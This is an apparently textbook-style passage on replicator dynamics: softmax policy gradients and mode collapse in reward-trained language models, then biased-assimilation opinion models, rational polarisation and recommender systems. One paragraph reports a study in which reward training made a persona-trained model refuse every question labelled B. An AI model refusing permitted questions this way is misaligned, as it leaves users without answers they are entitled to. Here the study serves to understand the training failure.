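Machine learning adds a further kind of learner, whose probabilities come from adjustable scores. If z_i is the score of option i, then

p_i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all options)

This formula is called softmax. Language models use it to pick each next word, and in reinforcement learning a developer adjusts the scores to raise the average reward R. If each score rises at a rate equal to its option's reward, the scores are running totals of reward and the probabilities follow the replicator equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows that the natural gradient changes the scores this way. The natural gradient takes the steepest route to higher average reward, measuring distance by the change in the probabilities.

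The ordinary gradient measures distance by the change in the scores, which gives a different rule. A small rise in z_i raises p_i by p_i × (1 − p_i) per unit and lowers every other p_j by p_i × p_j. The effect on R is p_i × r_i − p_i × R, so

rate of change of z_i = p_i × (r_i − R)

The extra factor p_i means that a rare option's score hardly moves, however good the option is. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) show that with two options, the better one's probability x grows at a rate of 2 × x² × (1 − x)² times the difference in reward. In the replicator equation, the rate is x × (1 − x) times that difference. At x = 0.01 the ordinary gradient is about 50 times slower.

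The factor also separates equally good options. Suppose options A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2 and C has an advantage of −0.8. The replicator equation drives C's probability towards zero and keeps the ratio of A to B at 5 to 3. Under the ordinary gradient, the scores of A, B and C initially change at rates of 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16, so A's probability immediately starts to grow relative to B's.

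| Probability of C | Replicator: A and B | Time | Ordinary gradient: A and B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.59 and 0.36 | 1.6 | 0.66 and 0.29 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0.62 and 0.37 | 3.2 | 0.78 and 0.21 | 63 |
| 0.001 | 0.62 and 0.37 | 5.5 | 0.90 and 0.10 | about 570 |

In the limit only A is left. Let v_i = e^(−z_i), so that a high score means a small v_i. Under the ordinary gradient, v_i changes at a rate of −(r_i − R) divided by the sum in the softmax formula. This rate is the same for A and B, so the difference v_B − v_A never changes. If the scores start as the logarithms of the probabilities, v_A is 2 and v_B is 3.33, and the difference stays at 1.33. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that v_A keeps falling and v_C grows without limit, but leave open how far apart A and B end up. The answer follows from a fact in Li (2025), *Logit Dynamics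 in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, that the changes in the scores always add up to zero. The product of v_A, v_B and v_C is therefore constant, so v_A × v_B must shrink to zero as v_C grows. Since v_B cannot fall below 1.33, v_A goes to zero, and the ratio of A's probability to B's, which equals v_B / v_A, grows without limit.

If the starting probabilities of A and B were swapped, the learner would end with only B. So two learners with the same rewards and mild, opposite leanings end up with opposite options, without any chance events. Under the replicator equation, both would have ended with a mixture of A and B.

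### Collapse onto one outcome

Developers often want a model to keep several good answers, such as when it proposes candidate drugs. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, use the rule above to explain why models trained by reward tend to settle on one or a few. They derive that the logarithm of p_i / p_j changes at the rate p_i × (r_i − R) − p_j × (r_j − R), and describe the result as the rich getting richer.

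Their conclusion that collapse happens even when all rewards are equal goes too far. In that case every advantage is zero, so the average change is zero too. The probabilities of A and B move apart only if there is a worse option, such as C, or by chance, as with the commuter. In one of their experiments, two outcomes had the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. GRPO, a common training algorithm, ended up producing the outcome with 35 paths nearly every time, despite a bonus for exploration. If those were the only two ways an episode could end, their theorem alone cannot explain this, and chance or the network's shared parameters must have played a part.

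They fix this by dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome. The score of option i then changes at a rate of r_i − p_i × (sum of all rewards). In the example, the scores of A, B and C initially change at rates of 0, +0.4 and −0.4, and A and B each end at a probability of one half. The payoff r_i / p_i has the form k × x^(p − 1), with k = r_i, x = p_i and a growth exponent p of 0, so every option settles at a share proportional to its reward.

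Sinha and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, with three kinds of puzzle that have many correct answers. They measured what fraction of the correct answers the trained model could produce.

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cause-and-effect graphs | 16% | 44% |
| Reconstructing 3D structures from above | 32% | 90% |
| Finding logical rules | 9.5% | 61% |

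In a drug-design task, a model trained with the remedy found 1,580 different molecules above a strict quality threshold, compared with 418 for an established method. The remedy also has drawbacks. An outcome with half the reward of another keeps half as large a share, which is undesirable when only the best outcome is acceptable. The remedy also has to estimate probabilities from small groups of samples. On the cause-and-effect puzzles, the recovery rate varied between 18% and 44% depending on the group size and a cap on the correction, with no steady trend.

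When one option is better in training, keeping a variety of answers matters less, but the training conditions then decide which option survives. Barzdukas and colleagues taught a language model to respond about half the time as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and otherwise as "Bob", who does the reverse. When they then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, the model came to always respond as Alice. It refused every question labelled B, although the questions under the two labels were the same.

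## A single opinion under biased listening

Under the averaging rule, nobody can move past the most extreme opinion they hear. Dandekar and colleagues removed this limit by having each person give extra weight to whatever part of the neighbours' views agrees with her own. The idea comes from the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper, who reported in 1979 that people grew more extreme after reading mixed evidence.

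### The update rule

Let x be a person's opinion and w the weight she gives it. The ties to her neighbours have a total strength of d. Each neighbour's opinion times the strength of the tie, added up over all neighbours, gives s, their support for position 1. The remainder, d − s, is their support for position 0. The averaging rule is then

new x = (w × x + s) / (w + d)

Dandekar and colleagues multiply the support for position 1 by x^b and the support for position 0 by (1 − x)^b:

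new x = (w × x + x^b × s) / (w + x^b × s + (1 − x)^b × (d − s))

The bias exponent b is zero or positive. At b = 0 both factors are 1, which leaves the averaging rule. At b = 1 a person with an opinion of 0.7 multiplies support for her side by 0.7 and support for the other side by 0.3, and at b = 2 the factors are 0.49 and 0.09.

Suppose Nora, another resident in the main street debate, gets her news from sources whose average support for closing the street is 0.6. Let w = 1 and d = 1, so that s = 0.6 and d − s = 0.4. If Nora's own support is 0.7, the averaging rule moves her to 0.65, halfway to her sources' average. With b = 1 she instead moves to (0.7 + 0.42) / (1 + 0.42 + 0.12) = 0.727, becoming more extreme even though her sources are on average more moderate than she is.

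### The replicator form

A factor of x comes out of the top of the fraction, which suggests these payoffs for the two positions:

payoff of position 1 = w + s × x^(b − 1)

payoff of position 0 = w + (d − s) × (1 − x)^(b − 1)

Multiplying the first by x gives w × x + x^b × s, the top of the fraction. Weighting both payoffs by their shares and adding them gives w + x^b × s + (1 − x)^b × (d − s), the bottom. So the rule is

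new x = x × payoff of position 1 / average payoff

This is the discrete replicator equation, and the algebra works for every b. When Nora's opinion is 0.7 and b = 1, the payoffs are 1.6 and 1.4 and their weighted average is 1.54, so her new opinion is 0.7 × 1.6 / 1.54 = 0.727, as before.

The averaging rule, which never hardens anyone's opinion, can also be written in replicator form, so the form alone cannot explain why opinions harden. Any rule that turns one share into another has this form if the payoff is defined as the new share divided by the old one. Whether opinions harden depends on how the payoffs vary with x. At b = 0 the payoff of position 1 is w + s / x, which falls as x rises, so whichever position she favours less than her neighbours do gains share until her opinion matches theirs.

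These are the payoffs k × x^(p − 1) from the growth law for molecules, apart from the constant w. The bias exponent b replaces the growth exponent p, and the neighbours' support for each position replaces the constant k for each type of molecule. Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, explain that exponents above 1 arise when it takes two or more molecules to make another.

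Dandekar and colleagues use a similar picture for the opinion model. They describe the case b = 1 with an urn of red and blue balls, where x is the fraction of red. The person looks at a random ball from a neighbour's urn and a random ball from her own. If the colours match, she adds a ball of that colour and throws out a random ball. Otherwise she does nothing. A red ball therefore replaces a blue one with probability x × s × (1 − x), and a blue ball replaces a red one with probability (1 − x) × (1 − s) × x. The difference is x × (1 − x) × (2s − 1), the replicator equation for two types with payoffs of s and 1 − s. For b = 2 she would look at two of her own balls and act only if all three matched.

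The self-weight w adds the same amount to both payoffs, so it does not affect which position has the higher payoff. Like the background payoff in a population, it slows the change without altering its direction.

### Four values of the exponent

The table follows Nora from 0.5 under four values of b. The last column starts her at 0.3 instead.

| Round | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 2, from 0.3 |
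|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.541 | 0.533 | 0.520 | 0.283 |
| 5 | 0.597 | 0.635 | 0.661 | 0.644 | 0.196 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.792 | 0.871 | 0.079 |
| 20 | 0.600 | 0.691 | 0.935 | 0.998 | 0.004 |
| 35 | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The more biased Nora is, the less her opinion moves in the first round. At 0.5, the factors x^b and (1 − x)^b shrink both kinds of support equally, so bias initially makes her give her sources less weight. Bias moves her further only later, when her opinion has shifted from 0.5 and the factors favour the side she leans towards.

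With b = 0 she ends at the average of her sources' opinions. With b = 0.5 she ends at 0.69, which is a mild case of hardening if every source is at 0.6, but is within the range of what she hears if six sources are at 1 and four are at 0. The model gives the same result in both cases because it uses only the total s.

With b = 1 the payoffs are fixed at 1.6 and 1.4, so the ratio of her support for closing the street to her support for keeping it open grows by a factor of 8/7 in each round. Her opinion passes 0.99 when this ratio exceeds 99 to 1, which takes 35 rounds. It would take 12 rounds if she put no weight on her own opinion, and 219 with w = 9.

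With b = 2, the outcome depends on where she starts. From 0.5 she goes to 1, but from 0.3 she goes to 0, even though most of what she hears supports closing the street.

### The threshold

Theorem 1 of Dandekar and colleagues covers one person in a fixed environment, meaning sources such as news media that influence her but that she does not influence. Let d = 1, so s is the sources' average opinion, somewhere between 0 and 1 but not at either end. For any b other than 1, they define a threshold

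T = s^(1 / (1 − b)) / (s^(1 / (1 − b)) + (1 − s)^(1 / (1 − b)))

If b is below 1, a person who starts anywhere strictly between 0 and 1 moves steadily towards T. If b is above 1, someone who starts above T goes to 1, someone who starts below it goes to 0, and someone exactly at T stays there.

The proof follows from the replicator form. Dividing the update for one position by the update for the other gives

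new x / (1 − new x) = x / (1 − x) × (payoff of position 1 / payoff of position 0)

The opinion therefore rises whenever position 1 has the higher payoff. The payoffs are equal when s × x^(b − 1) = (1 − s) × (1 − x)^(b − 1), and solving this for x gives T. When b is above 1, position 1's payoff increases with x and position 0's decreases, so above T the opinion rises in every round. Because the opinion cannot exceed 1, it must converge, and it converges to 1 because that is the only value above T that the rule leaves unchanged. When b is below 1, the payoffs change in the opposite direction and the opinion returns to T from either side.

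For Nora's sources, with s = 0.6, the thresholds are as follows.

| b | T | Effect on other opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | attracts |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | attracts |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | attracts |
| 1.1 | 0.02 | repels |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | repels |
| 2 | 0.40 | repels |
| 4 | 0.47 | repels |

As b grows, T approaches one half, so where a person ends up depends almost entirely on which side of one half she starts on. At b = 2, T is 1 − s, so her opinion goes to 1 if its starting value and her sources' average add up to more than 1.

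The case b = 1 needs separate treatment because the formula for T then divides by zero. In their 2012 preprint, Dandekar and colleagues remark that T tends to s as b tends to 1, but their formula gives that limit as b tends to 0. Near b = 1, T is close to one end of the scale, as the table shows. In the published version of 2013, they corrected the limit to 1, one half or 0, depending on whether s is above, equal to or below one half. This is the limit from below. As b tends to 1 from above, with s above one half, T tends to 0 but repels opinions instead of attracting them, so nearly everyone still ends at 1.

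At b = 1 the map's payoffs are w + s and w + 1 − s. Neither depends on x, so the opinion converges to the position the sources favour from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. If s is one half, the opinion stays where it started.

In *Analysis of a Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics Model with Biased Assimilation*, Xia, Ye and colleagues (2019) classify bias as weak, intermediate or strong by how a person's opinion moves in this balanced case, where her neighbours support both ends equally. With weak bias (below 1), she drifts to the middle, though more slowly than under the averaging rule. With intermediate bias (exactly 1), she stays where she is. With strong bias (above 1), she moves to whichever extreme she already leans towards. The mixed evidence of Lord, Ross and Lepper resembles this balanced case, so the model reproduces people becoming more extreme after reading it only if the bias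 is strong.

Strong bias is also necessary for two people with the same sources to end at opposite extremes. Ana, at 0.3, and Dan, at 0.7, both moved towards 1 when they used Bayes' rule on the same news, because its payoffs were the same for both of them. The same happens here at b = 1. At b = 2, the payoffs of the two positions are 1.18 and 1.28 for Ana but 1.42 and 1.12 for Dan. After ten rounds with Nora's sources, Ana is at 0.08 and Dan is at 0.99.

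### The ends of the scale

With b above 0, a person at exactly 0 or 1 stays there, because the factor for the other side is zero. With b between 0 and 1, even the slightest doubt moves her away from that extreme. If b = 0.5 and Nora's support for closing the street has fallen to 0.0001, that position's payoff is 1 + 0.6 × 100 = 61, compared with about 1.4 for the other, so her support grows quickly.

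Kovács and colleagues criticised the same unlimited payoff for rare types in the growth law for molecules, because real molecules have a maximum copying rate. Nobody has a comparable measurement for opinions, so the model's prediction that weakly biased people always keep some sympathy for the other side depends on the choice of formula. A different formula that gave the same results for moderate opinions could let that sympathy disappear.

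### Is hardening a mistake?

If x is the probability that a person gives to a claim, the case b = 1 is Bayes' rule with payoffs as likelihoods. In each round, Nora treats what she hears as evidence that closing the street would help the town, with a likelihood ratio of 8/7. Moving from 0.5 to 0.533 after the first round is reasonable. But in the second round she hears the same opinions from the same sources and updates again as if they were new evidence. After 35 rounds she is as confident as someone who has heard 35 independent reports of that strength.

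If there were 35 independent reports, 0.99 would be the right answer. Hardening is an error here only because the evidence is the same each time. If the correct probability is 0.533, someone who holds it can expect a squared error of 0.25, while someone at 0.99 can expect 0.46.

Other values of b distort a different part of the calculation. Without self-weight, the update rule becomes

ln(new x / (1 − new x)) = b × ln(x / (1 − x)) + ln(s / (1 − s))

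The first term is what she already believed and the last is what she has just heard. Bayes' rule adds the two, which is the case b = 1. With b = 2 she counts her earlier opinion twice, with b = 0.5 she gives it half weight, and with b = 0 she drops it and adopts her neighbours' view. So strong bias would be a mistake even if every round brought new evidence.

*Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) examines whether people whose opinions become predictably more extreme must be irrational. It explains that standard Bayesian reasoning has a property called Reflection: a person's present probability for a claim must equal the average of the probabilities she might rationally hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose Nora gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that closing the street would help, and is waiting for a survey of shopkeepers. The survey will be favourable with probability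 0.8 if closing the street would help and 0.4 if it would not. A favourable survey has a probability of 0.6 and would raise her probability to 0.667, while an unfavourable one has a probability of 0.4 and would lower it to 0.25. The average is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5, so she cannot expect the survey to make her more confident on average, even though it is more likely to be favourable.

In the fixed environment with b = 1, Nora violates Reflection, since anyone who knows her habits can foresee that she will go from 0.5 to 0.99. This exposes her to a sure loss. At the start she would accept 50 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if closing the street helps the town. After 35 rounds she would buy it back for 99 pence, leaving her 49 pence poorer whether or not closing helps. The averaging rule also violates Reflection, though less badly, since Nora can foresee that it will take her from 0.5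 to 0.6.

Dorst argues that real people violate Reflection all the time. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study and had no view on a disputed distinction in the philosophy of language. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction and most at Harvard rejected it, so he could have foreseen how each choice would affect his opinion. Political opinions can be predictable in the same way. In a 2018 poll, 89% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats agreed that guns increase safety, and a young person with no opinion who moves to a liberal city or a conservative town can guess which view they will come to hold.

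Many models show that standard Bayesians can move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Dorst replies that they cannot expect this in advance, because the opposite evidence would have brought them closer together. The models in which people can foresee their own polarisation use updates that make them less accurate by their own estimate. Dorst's examples include a model by DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel in which people, like Nora, fail to allow for repetition.

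### Dorst's defence

Dorst nevertheless thinks that foreseeable polarisation can be rational if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it leaves a person rationally unsure how confident she ought to be. In his example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make a word. She was given a string that can be completed if a fair coin landed heads, and one that can't if it landed tails, so her initial credence that there is a word is one half. If she finds a word, she knows the string can be completed. If she doesn't, there may be no word, or she may be missing an obvious one.

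Dorst supposes that when there is a word to find, she finds it half the time. He also supposes that strings with a completion look slightly more like words, and that she is sensitive to this but can't tell for certain that she is.

| What happens | Probability | Opinion, standard Bayesian | Opinion, ambiguous evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No word exists | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A word exists, but she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
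| She finds the word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

With ambiguous evidence, Haley is never further from the truth than the standard Bayesian and sometimes closer. But on average her confidence rises from 0.50 to 0.58, so Reflection fails. Dorst counts an update as rational if the person would prefer to let her later self make her decisions, and Haley's update meets this standard. He proves that the standard is equivalent to Reflection if people can always tell which opinions are rational. Foreseeable polarisation can therefore be rational by this standard only when evidence is ambiguous.

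He tested the idea with people who knew that a fair coin had decided what they would see. Half of them got strings with a completion when the coin landed heads, and the other half when it landed tails. Afterwards, average confidence in heads was 57.7% in the first group and 36.3% in the second. Other participants drew marbles from urns, where a black marble was conclusive and a red one was weak but clear evidence. Their opinions diverged much less, which suggests that ambiguity, and not just weak evidence on one side, caused most of the effect.

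A shift from 0.50 to 0.58 is small, but Haley can repeat the exercise with many coins. Her average confidence in heads rises to about 0.58, so she becomes almost certain that more than half the coins landed heads, and she could have foreseen this at the start. Someone who gets completable strings on tails becomes almost certain of the opposite. Dorst shows that no sequence of updates that fully meets the first standard of rationality can end this way, so he uses a weaker one. He lets Haley forget each string once she has formed an opinion, and asks only that each update improve her opinions on the questions she cares about. He accepts that some readers will reject the argument at this step.

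On this account, biased assimilation also involves a search for flaws, and people spend more time searching studies that contradict them. Finding a flaw gives clear evidence, but failing to find one is ambiguous, so scrutinising only the opposing studies tends to strengthen the original view. Dorst argues that this can be sensible at each step, because people are better at finding flaws in arguments against their own position and so learn more from examining them. In his simulations, two groups started at 50% and always examined the study they expected to make them most accurate. They moved apart because each was better at finding flaws on a different side.

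*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, defends the standard view. It argues that Haley should assign probabilities in advance to everything she might observe, including a vague impression that the string looks like a word. Bayes' rule then determines her opinion in every case, and Reflection holds again. If people fail to do this in practice, their foreseeable shifts are approximation errors. The disagreement is over whether a rational person can always tell what she has observed. Haley can take account of her vague impression only if she knows whether she had it, and Dorst's example assumes that she does not.

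A comment under the reply adds a betting argument. Someone could buy a bet on heads from Haley for 50 pence and later buy a bet on tails at whatever price she then thinks fair, so that the two together always pay £1. With the numbers in the table, the buyer loses 17 pence if there is no word, gains 17 if Haley misses one and gains 50 if she finds it. The buyer gains about 8 pence on average but loses half the time. The charge against Haley is therefore weaker than the one against Nora, because Haley's shifts could lose her money on average but don't expose her to a sure loss. Meeting Dorst's standard protects her only against bets with terms fixed in advance, and the price of the second bet here depends on her opinion.

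Even if Dorst's argument succeeds, it does little to defend Nora. Haley learns something from a new string each time, whereas Nora hears the same 0.6 in every round. To defend her, one would have to treat each round as a new batch of stories that she scrutinises selectively. With b = 1 and an opinion of 0.7, she would accept 70% of the stories on her side and 30% of the others. Out of six stories for closing the street and four against, she would keep on average 4.2 and 1.2, so 78% of the stories she kept would support her view. If she knew she was filtering this way, she could correct for it, and the model contains no ambiguity that would excuse her for not doing so.

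## Hardening on a social network

Nora's news sources kept the same views whatever she thought. With a bias exponent of 0.5, they drew her opinion up to 0.69 and held it there. In a real town, the people she listens to also listen to her and to one another, so their opinions change while hers does. Her opinion then has no fixed views to hold it in place, and this mutual influence also determines whether people harden towards the same extreme or different ones.

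### Two districts that hear each other

Take the town with a northern and a southern district again, but let residents listen to both. Every northerner has the same support x for closing the main street, and every southerner has support y. The homophily ratio h is the weight of a person's ties inside their own district divided by the weight of their ties to the other one. With h = 9, residents give nine tenths of their attention to their own district, and with h = 1 they split it equally. A northerner therefore hears an average support of

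s = (h × x + y) / (h + 1)

With b = 1, the two positions have payoffs of s and 1 − s, so the replicator equation is x × (1 − x) × (2s − 1). Inserting s, and doing the same for the south, gives two coupled equations:

rate of change of x = x × (1 − x) × [h × (2x − 1) + (2y − 1)] / (h + 1)

rate of change of y = y × (1 − y) × [h × (2y − 1) + (2x − 1)] / (h + 1)

Suppose the north is almost at 1 and the south almost at 0. Of the opinions a northerner hears, a share h / (h + 1) supports closing the street and 1 / (h + 1) opposes it, so the payoff difference is (h − 1) / (h + 1). If h is above 1, this is positive, and any remaining doubt in the north shrinks. The same holds in reverse for the south, so opposed extremes are stable exactly when h exceeds 1. Extreme consensus is stable for any h, because everyone hears only one side.

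Both kinds of ending are possible when h is above 1, so the start decides between them. Near neutrality, write x = ½ + p and y = ½ + q, where p and q are small. The equations become

rate of change of p = (h × p + q) / (2 × (h + 1))

and the same with p and q exchanged. If both districts lean the same way by the same amount, q = p and the leaning grows at a rate of ½. If they lean opposite ways, q = −p and the leaning grows at a rate of only (h − 1) / (2 × (h + 1)). That is 0.1 for h = 1.5, 0.25 for h = 3 and 0.4 for h = 9. However strongly people prefer their own district, the opposed leaning never grows as fast as the shared one.

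Suppose the north starts at 0.6 and the south at 0.45. The average is 0.525, so the shared leaning is 0.025. The opposed leaning, each district's distance from the average, is 0.075. It starts three times as large as the shared leaning but grows more slowly. The table gives both districts' opinions for three values of h.

| Time | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 and 0.45 | 0.60 and 0.45 | 0.60 and 0.45 |
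| 2 | 0.64 and 0.49 | 0.68 and 0.44 | 0.72 and 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.73 and 0.60 | 0.81 and 0.47 | 0.87 and 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.88 and 0.80 | 0.93 and 0.57 | 0.97 and 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.00 and 0.99 | 1.00 and 0.94 | 1.00 and 0.02 |

With h = 9 the town polarises, and with h = 1 it reaches extreme consensus. With h = 3 opposed extremes are stable, but the town doesn't reach them. The south drifts slightly away from the north at first, but the north hardens faster and pulls the south back across the middle. Once northern support reaches 1, the south joins the north unless southern support is below (h − 1) / (2h), which is 0.33 for h = 3 and 0.44 for h = 9.

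If the south had started at 0.4, the two districts would have been exact mirror images with no shared leaning, and they would have polarised with any h above 1.

### The disagreement index

Most of what Dandekar and colleagues prove about two groups concerns this mirror-image case. They call their tie-by-tie total of squared gaps the network disagreement index:

index = sum of w_ij × (x_i − x_j)² over all ties

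Their theorem that averaging never raises the index has a geometric explanation. Averaging moves each person's opinion in the direction that lowers the index, by an amount that depends on the total weight of their ties and their self-weight. This step can go past the point where the index is lowest, but Dandekar and colleagues show that it never goes far enough to raise the index. In the worst case, two people keep swapping opinions, as Ruth and Sam would without self-weight, and the index stays the same.

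For biased listeners, they analyse two equal groups in which nobody puts weight on their own opinion, everyone has the same b, and the groups start at x_0 and 1 − x_0, with x_0 above one half. Their Theorem 4 gives three outcomes:

| Bias exponent | Outcome |
|---|---|
| b ≥ 1 | The groups go to 1 and 0 |
| 2 / (h + 1) ≤ b < 1 | The groups stay apart at some x̂ and 1 − x̂ |
| b < 2 / (h + 1) | Both groups go to one half |

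The threshold follows from the logarithmic form of the update rule, in which the old opinion has weight b and the neighbours' average has weight 1. For small mirror-image leanings, s deviates from one half by (h − 1) / (h + 1) times as much as x does. Each round therefore multiplies the leaning by b + (h − 1) / (h + 1), which is above 1 when b is above 2 / (h + 1). At exactly the threshold, the groups converge to one half, because that is the only solution of the function used in the proof, although the theorem as stated has them staying apart.

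With b = ½, the final opinion x̂ can be calculated by hand from x̂ / (1 − x̂) = q², where q + 1/q = h − 1. The groups meet in the middle if h is 3 or less. They end at 0.80 and 0.20 for h = 3.5, at 0.87 and 0.13 for h = 4, and at 0.98 and 0.02 for h = 9. "Persistent disagreement", Dandekar and colleagues' name for the outcome between consensus and polarisation, can therefore be almost as extreme as polarisation. Whether the process counts as polarising under their index depends on the starting opinions. With h = 9, groups that start at 0.7 and 0.3 move apart, while groups that start at 0.99 and 0.01 move slightly closer together.

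The groups reach moderate consensus only if they start at mirror-image positions, such as 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose h = 3 and b = 0.25, which is below the threshold of 0.5, and the groups start at 0.7 and 0.31 instead. After ten rounds they are near the middle, at 0.55 and 0.53, but they keep moving, and after 25 rounds both are above 0.99.

Persistent disagreement is also fragile when h is barely large enough to allow it. With b = ½, disagreement can persist for any h above 3, but a small shared leaning grows and destroys it unless h is above 2 + √5 (about 4.24). Starnini and colleagues summarise the literature as showing that biased assimilation promotes polarisation when the network has enough homophily. For groups that don't start as mirror images, this is a better guide than the theorem, under which any preference for one's own group is enough once b reaches 1.

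### Agreement hardens

When everyone agrees, s equals x, and without self-weight the update rule reduces to

new odds = old odds^(1 + b)

Two friends who both start at 0.6 (odds of 1.5) pass 0.99 after six rounds with b = ½, although neither heard a view stronger than their own. Nora had the same bias but stopped short of the extreme, because her sources didn't harden along with her.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2018) prove in *Dynamics of Opinions with Social Biases* that if every opinion in a connected network starts below one half, every opinion goes to 0, and if every opinion starts above one half, every opinion goes to 1. This holds for any positive bias, which may differ from person to person. They also bound the speed of convergence. If everyone starts at 0.4 or below and gives equal weight to their own opinion and their neighbours', the highest opinion in the network falls by at least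 5% each round when the bias b is 1, and by at least 0.9% when b is 0.1.

The result still holds if influence runs only one way and if people change whom they listen to. Apart from mild limits on the weights, it requires only that everyone hears someone at least once within some fixed number of rounds. The network doesn't have to be connected, because people who all start on the same side go to the same extreme whether or not they are in contact.

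A network where everyone is at exactly one half will also move away from that state once the slightest shared leaning appears. Chen and colleagues and Xia and colleagues both prove this for every positive bias b. Xia and colleagues add that the neutral state becomes stable if b is slightly negative and people keep some weight on their own opinion. A negative b means that people give extra weight to the side they favour less, so in this model moderation lasts only among people with a slight bias against their own view.

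Other balanced states exist. Suppose eight people sit in a ring, each hearing their two neighbours, with opinions of 0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Each person's neighbours average exactly 0.5, so with b = 1 nobody's opinion changes. Chen and colleagues prove that states of this kind are also unstable, and conjecture that the same is true of most states in which nobody is at an extreme.

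### How many allies an opinion needs

Extreme consensus is stable under any positive bias. The bias exponent matters much more for a network that has already split, with some people at 1 and the rest at 0. The payoffs show why. Let A be the total weight of a person's ties to people at her own end, O the weight of her ties to the other end, w her self-weight and ε her small remaining doubt. Then, approximately,

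payoff of her own position = w + A

payoff of the other position = w + O × ε^(b − 1)

Under weak bias (b < 1), the factor ε^(b − 1) grows without limit as her doubt shrinks, as it did for Nora, so a single tie to the other side makes the doubt grow again. With b = 1, the factor is 1, and she holds her position if her allies outweigh her opponents. Under strong bias (b > 1), the factor shrinks to zero, and she needs only one ally to hold her position.

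| Bias | A split into two extremes lasts if everyone has |
|---|---|
| Weak (b < 1) | no ties to the other side |
| Intermediate (b = 1) | more weight on their own side than on the other |
| Strong (b > 1) | at least one tie to their own side |

The theorems of Xia and colleagues fit this count. In a network where everyone influences everyone else, directly or through others, somebody must have a tie across the divide, so a full split is never stable under weak bias. In a network of two groups with more ties inside than across, a split along group lines is stable under intermediate and strong bias. If ten people all listen to each other equally and split five against five, each has four allies and five opponents, so the split is unstable with b = 1. Under strong bias it is stable, as is any split of such a group with at least two people on each side.

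Chen and colleagues numerically tested a ring of ten people with b = 3, starting close to each of the 1,024 ways of placing them at the two extremes. For most minority sizes, they found that some arrangements were stable and others unstable. Judging by the number of allies each person has, a lone dissenter gives way, but two dissenters hold out if they are neighbours.

A star network, in which everyone listens only to one person in the centre, cannot stay split under any positive bias, because anyone who disagrees with the centre has no ally. Xia and colleagues report that their simulations never polarised on stars or chains. The result for chains cannot hold for every set of starting opinions, because when two neighbours at 1 sit next to two neighbours at 0, each person has an ally and would keep their opinion under strong bias.

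The main simulations used two groups of 50, in which each person had four neighbours in their own group and two in the other, so h was 2. With strong bias and random starting opinions, everyone ended at 0 or 1, with people at both ends. Because both groups started at random, the two camps need not have followed group lines. With exponents between 0.8 and 0.9, and one group starting near 0.2 and the other near 0.8, the groups settled close to opposite extremes without reaching them. This agrees with Theorem 4, whose threshold for h = 2 is 0.67. With weaker bias and random starts, the whole network went to a single extreme increasingly often as the exponents approached zero.

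Chen and colleagues show that under the biased rule, hearing more support for a side always moves the listener towards that side, so contact with opponents only slows or reverses hardening. Some later models add a backfire effect, in which disagreement drives people apart. Alidou, Baligács and Hazła (2025) study a model of this kind in which an opinion covers several topics at once. Two people move closer if their views are positively correlated across the topics and further apart if the correlation is negative. Their paper, *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension*, proves that the population divides into two exactly opposite groups, however many topics there are.

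### When software chooses the neighbours

Online, a recommendation system partly decides whose tastes reach a person. Dandekar and colleagues model this with readers who own red and blue books, where x is the fraction of a reader's books that are red. A biased reader accepts a recommended red book with probability x and a blue one with probability 1 − x. If the system recommends red with probability r, the fraction of accepted books that are red is

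x × r / (x × r + (1 − x) × (1 − r))

which is again the discrete replicator equation, with payoffs of r and 1 − r. Dandekar and colleagues call a system polarising if, for a reader who owns mostly red books, this fraction is higher than x. An unbiased reader accepts both colours equally often, so the fraction is simply r.

They compare three simple systems. The first takes a random walk from the reader to one of her books, then to another owner of that book, and then to one of that person's books, which it recommends. The second picks one of her books at random and recommends the book most similar to it, judged by who owns both. The third takes many walks like the first system's and recommends the book they reach most often. The table gives the results for a reader with 70% red books, assuming readers' tastes are spread evenly over the whole scale.

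| System | Recommended books that are red | Accepted books that are red, biased reader |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 57% | 75% |
| Most similar book | 70% | 84% |
| Most visited book | 100% | 100% |

The first two systems polarise only biased readers, and Dandekar and colleagues prove this for any symmetrical distribution of tastes. The last system polarises even unbiased readers, because a slight majority of red books is enough to make every recommendation red. The model covers one recommendation at a time and assumes that readers buy only what the system offers, so it shows the direction of the effect in this simplified setting but doesn't estimate its size on a real platform.

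### Learning from approval

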